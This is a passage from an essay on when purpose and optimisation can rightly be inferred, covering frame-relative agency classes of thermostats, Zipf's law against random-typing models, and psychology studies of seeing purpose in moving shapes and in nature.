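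In a footnote, they object that Abel's view makes agency a property of the observer's perspective, and so not an objective feature of a system. They dislike this consequence, but that doesn't show that the view is false. A quantity can also be relative to a frame and still be objective, as velocity is.

Kagan and colleagues' own classes also depend on a frame. A basic thermostat never changes its rule. But if we count the householder as part of the system, and she turns the dial up whenever the house has been too cold, the system does change its rule in response to past results. They even list ordinary on/off thermostats under Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats, which also switch fully on or off, under Class II. The two can differ. A thermostat that starts heating at 19°C and stops at 21°C needs a memory, because its behaviour at 20°C depends on which threshold it crossed last. But someone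 who treats the two thresholds as one will put the same device in Class I.

Observers therefore still need a frame when they look at mechanisms. But if they share a frame, looking at mechanisms lets them test more than outward success, which helps when a result looks like an achievement but may have come about in some other way.

### Word frequencies and a typing monkey

In most long texts, a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank. If the most common word makes up 6% of a text, the second makes up about 3% and the third about 2%. The linguist George Kingsley Zipf, after whom this law is named, argued in 1949 that it arises because people communicate with the least possible effort. The mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot soon turned the idea into equations in which word frequencies that follow the law minimise the effort of conveying information, which made language seem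 optimised.

But a monkey hitting keys at random would produce a similar pattern. Suppose its typewriter has 26 letters, all equally likely. After each letter there is a 25% chance that the monkey hits the space bar and ends the word.

| Length of word | Number of possible words | Ranks | Frequency of each word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 letter | 26 | 1 to 26 | 0.96% |
| 2 letters | 676 | 27 to 702 | 0.028% |
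| 3 letters | 17,576 | 703 to 18,278 | 0.0008% |

With each extra letter there are 26 times as many words, and each is about 35 times rarer. If K is the number of letters and s is the chance of a space, frequency is therefore roughly proportional to

1 / rankᵃ, where a = 1 + ln(1/(1 − s)) / ln K.

Here a is 1.09, close to the value of 1 in Zipf's law. The monkey isn't trying to save effort or to say anything.

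*Statistical Patterns in Written Language* (2014) treats this model as a null hypothesis. If we couldn't distinguish real texts from random ones by their word frequencies, we could learn nothing about language from Zipf's law.

In fact, we can tell real texts from random ones. Ferrer-i-Cancho and Elvevåg (2010), in *Random Texts Do Not Exhibit the Real Zipf's Law-Like Rank Distribution*, compared ten English texts with random texts of the same length. The version of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* they used has 27,342 words, of which 2,574 are different. The monkey above would produce about 15,700 different words in a text that long. The monkey's word frequencies also fall in steps, because all words of the same length are equally likely. Giving the letters unequal probabilities smooths the steps, but random texts still failed the paper's statistical tests even when they used the letter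 frequencies of the real text.

Random typing also gets the frequencies of individual words wrong. "The" is the most common word in English, but a monkey typing at random would type every one-letter word more often. *Information content versus word length in natural language* (2013) adds that languages leave many short, pronounceable words unused.

These are good objections to random typing as a theory of language, but they don't make Zipf's inference sound. An approximate power law is still weak evidence of least effort, because a process in which effort plays no role can produce one. *The morphospace of language networks* also reports that, in a simple model of least effort, Zipf's law is possible but isn't the most frequent result. So even if we knew that language minimised effort, we couldn't conclude that it would follow Zipf's law.

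Ferrer-i-Cancho, Bentz and Seguin (2019), in *Optimal coding and the origins of Zipfian laws*, point out that random typing makes the shortest words the most frequent. This minimises the average length of a word, given how often each word occurs and that no two words can be the same. They conclude that random typing is an optimal coding process.

The text a monkey produces by typing at random is optimal in the sense that it scores well on a measure of efficiency, but that doesn't mean anything optimised it. Long words are rare in the text because a long run without a space is unlikely. If typing long words became exhausting, a person might start to abbreviate them, but the monkey would keep picking keys at random, because nothing in the process responds to efficiency.

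Petter Holme makes the general point in a 2025 essay, *The eureka fallacy of optimization*, using a different rival to Zipf's theory. In 1955 the economist Herbert Simon showed that a similar pattern arises if a text grows by occasionally adding a new word and otherwise repeating old ones in proportion to how often they have already appeared. Holme accepts that some optimisation occurs in language, since common words tend to be shorter. But he says this correlation is fairly weak and can't account for how closely texts follow Zipf's law. He concludes that anyone who explains something by optimisation has to show that it is happening, rather than assuming it and deriving the result. He thinks people often skip this step because such explanations are satisfying.

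### Triangles with motives

Psychologists have evidence that people readily see purpose. In 1944 Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed 34 students a short silent film in which two triangles and a disc moved around a rectangle with an opening like a door. They asked the students to write down what happened. Only one described the film in almost purely geometrical terms. Nearly all the others described living beings, usually people, and many told a story in which the large triangle was a bully.

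This shows how little it takes to make people think of agents, but not that they were mistaken. Heider and Simmel designed the movements, and Heider later recalled thinking of the small triangle and the disc as a couple and the large triangle as a bully who intruded on them. The students largely recovered his story, presumably without believing that a triangle had feelings.

A 2013 study by Deborah Kelemen, Joshua Rottman and Rebecca Seston is better evidence of error. They asked physical scientists to judge whether explanations were true or false. Some of the explanations gave a purpose to something in nature that doesn't have one, such as "Trees produce oxygen so that animals can breathe". Scientists who had to answer quickly accepted more of these explanations than those who had no time pressure. The rushed scientists remained accurate on the control statements, so they weren't just agreeing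 with everything.

Students and members of the public also did worse when hurried, and accepted more of these purposes overall than the scientists did. In a second experiment, humanities scholars did about as well as the scientists, which suggests that long education helps but scientific training adds little. Kelemen and her colleagues concluded that people default to explaining things by purpose, and that education teaches them to suppress the habit but does not remove it.

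In a 2018 paper, Emily Liquin and Tania Lombrozo found that people accept unwarranted purposes more often when a thing's structure fits the supposed function well, whether or not they are in a hurry. So people may be treating good fit as a quick sign of purpose, much as Paley did, rather than assuming that everything has one. The wording may also matter, because someone who quickly reads "trees produce oxygen so that animals can breathe" could take "so that" to mean "with the result that", which would make the sentence true.

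### A biased judge can still be right

People can see too many purposes in nature and still be right about some of them, so such studies don't show that purposes in nature are an illusion.

How much weight to give a biased judgement of purpose depends on how often the judge sees a purpose where there is one and how often she sees one where there isn't. Suppose she sees a purpose in 90% of the things that have one and in 30% of the things that don't. If half of the things she looks at have a purpose, 75% of her attributions will be correct, but if only a tenth do, 25% will be. Her bias is the same in both situations, and in both her judgement is some evidence of a purpose, because she is three times as likely to see one when it is there as when it isn't.

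If she saw purposes equally often whether or not they existed, her judgement would not be evidence for or against a purpose, and we would have to look for other evidence.

People seem to do better than that, at least with simple movements. In a 2009 study by Tao Gao, George Newman and Brian Scholl, people watched discs moving around a screen and had to say whether one was chasing another. They did well when the pursuer headed fairly directly for its target, and worse as its path became less direct. Their impression of a chase therefore depended partly on whether there was one.

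We have to examine the thing itself to find out whether an attribution of purpose is correct. A scientist in a hurry might accept both "Trees produce oxygen so that animals can breathe" and "Hearts beat so that blood circulates", and the same habit of mind could produce both answers. On the selected-effects account, the claim about hearts is true. The claim about trees is false because trees give off oxygen as a by-product of making sugar, and would do so even if there were no animals to breathe it.
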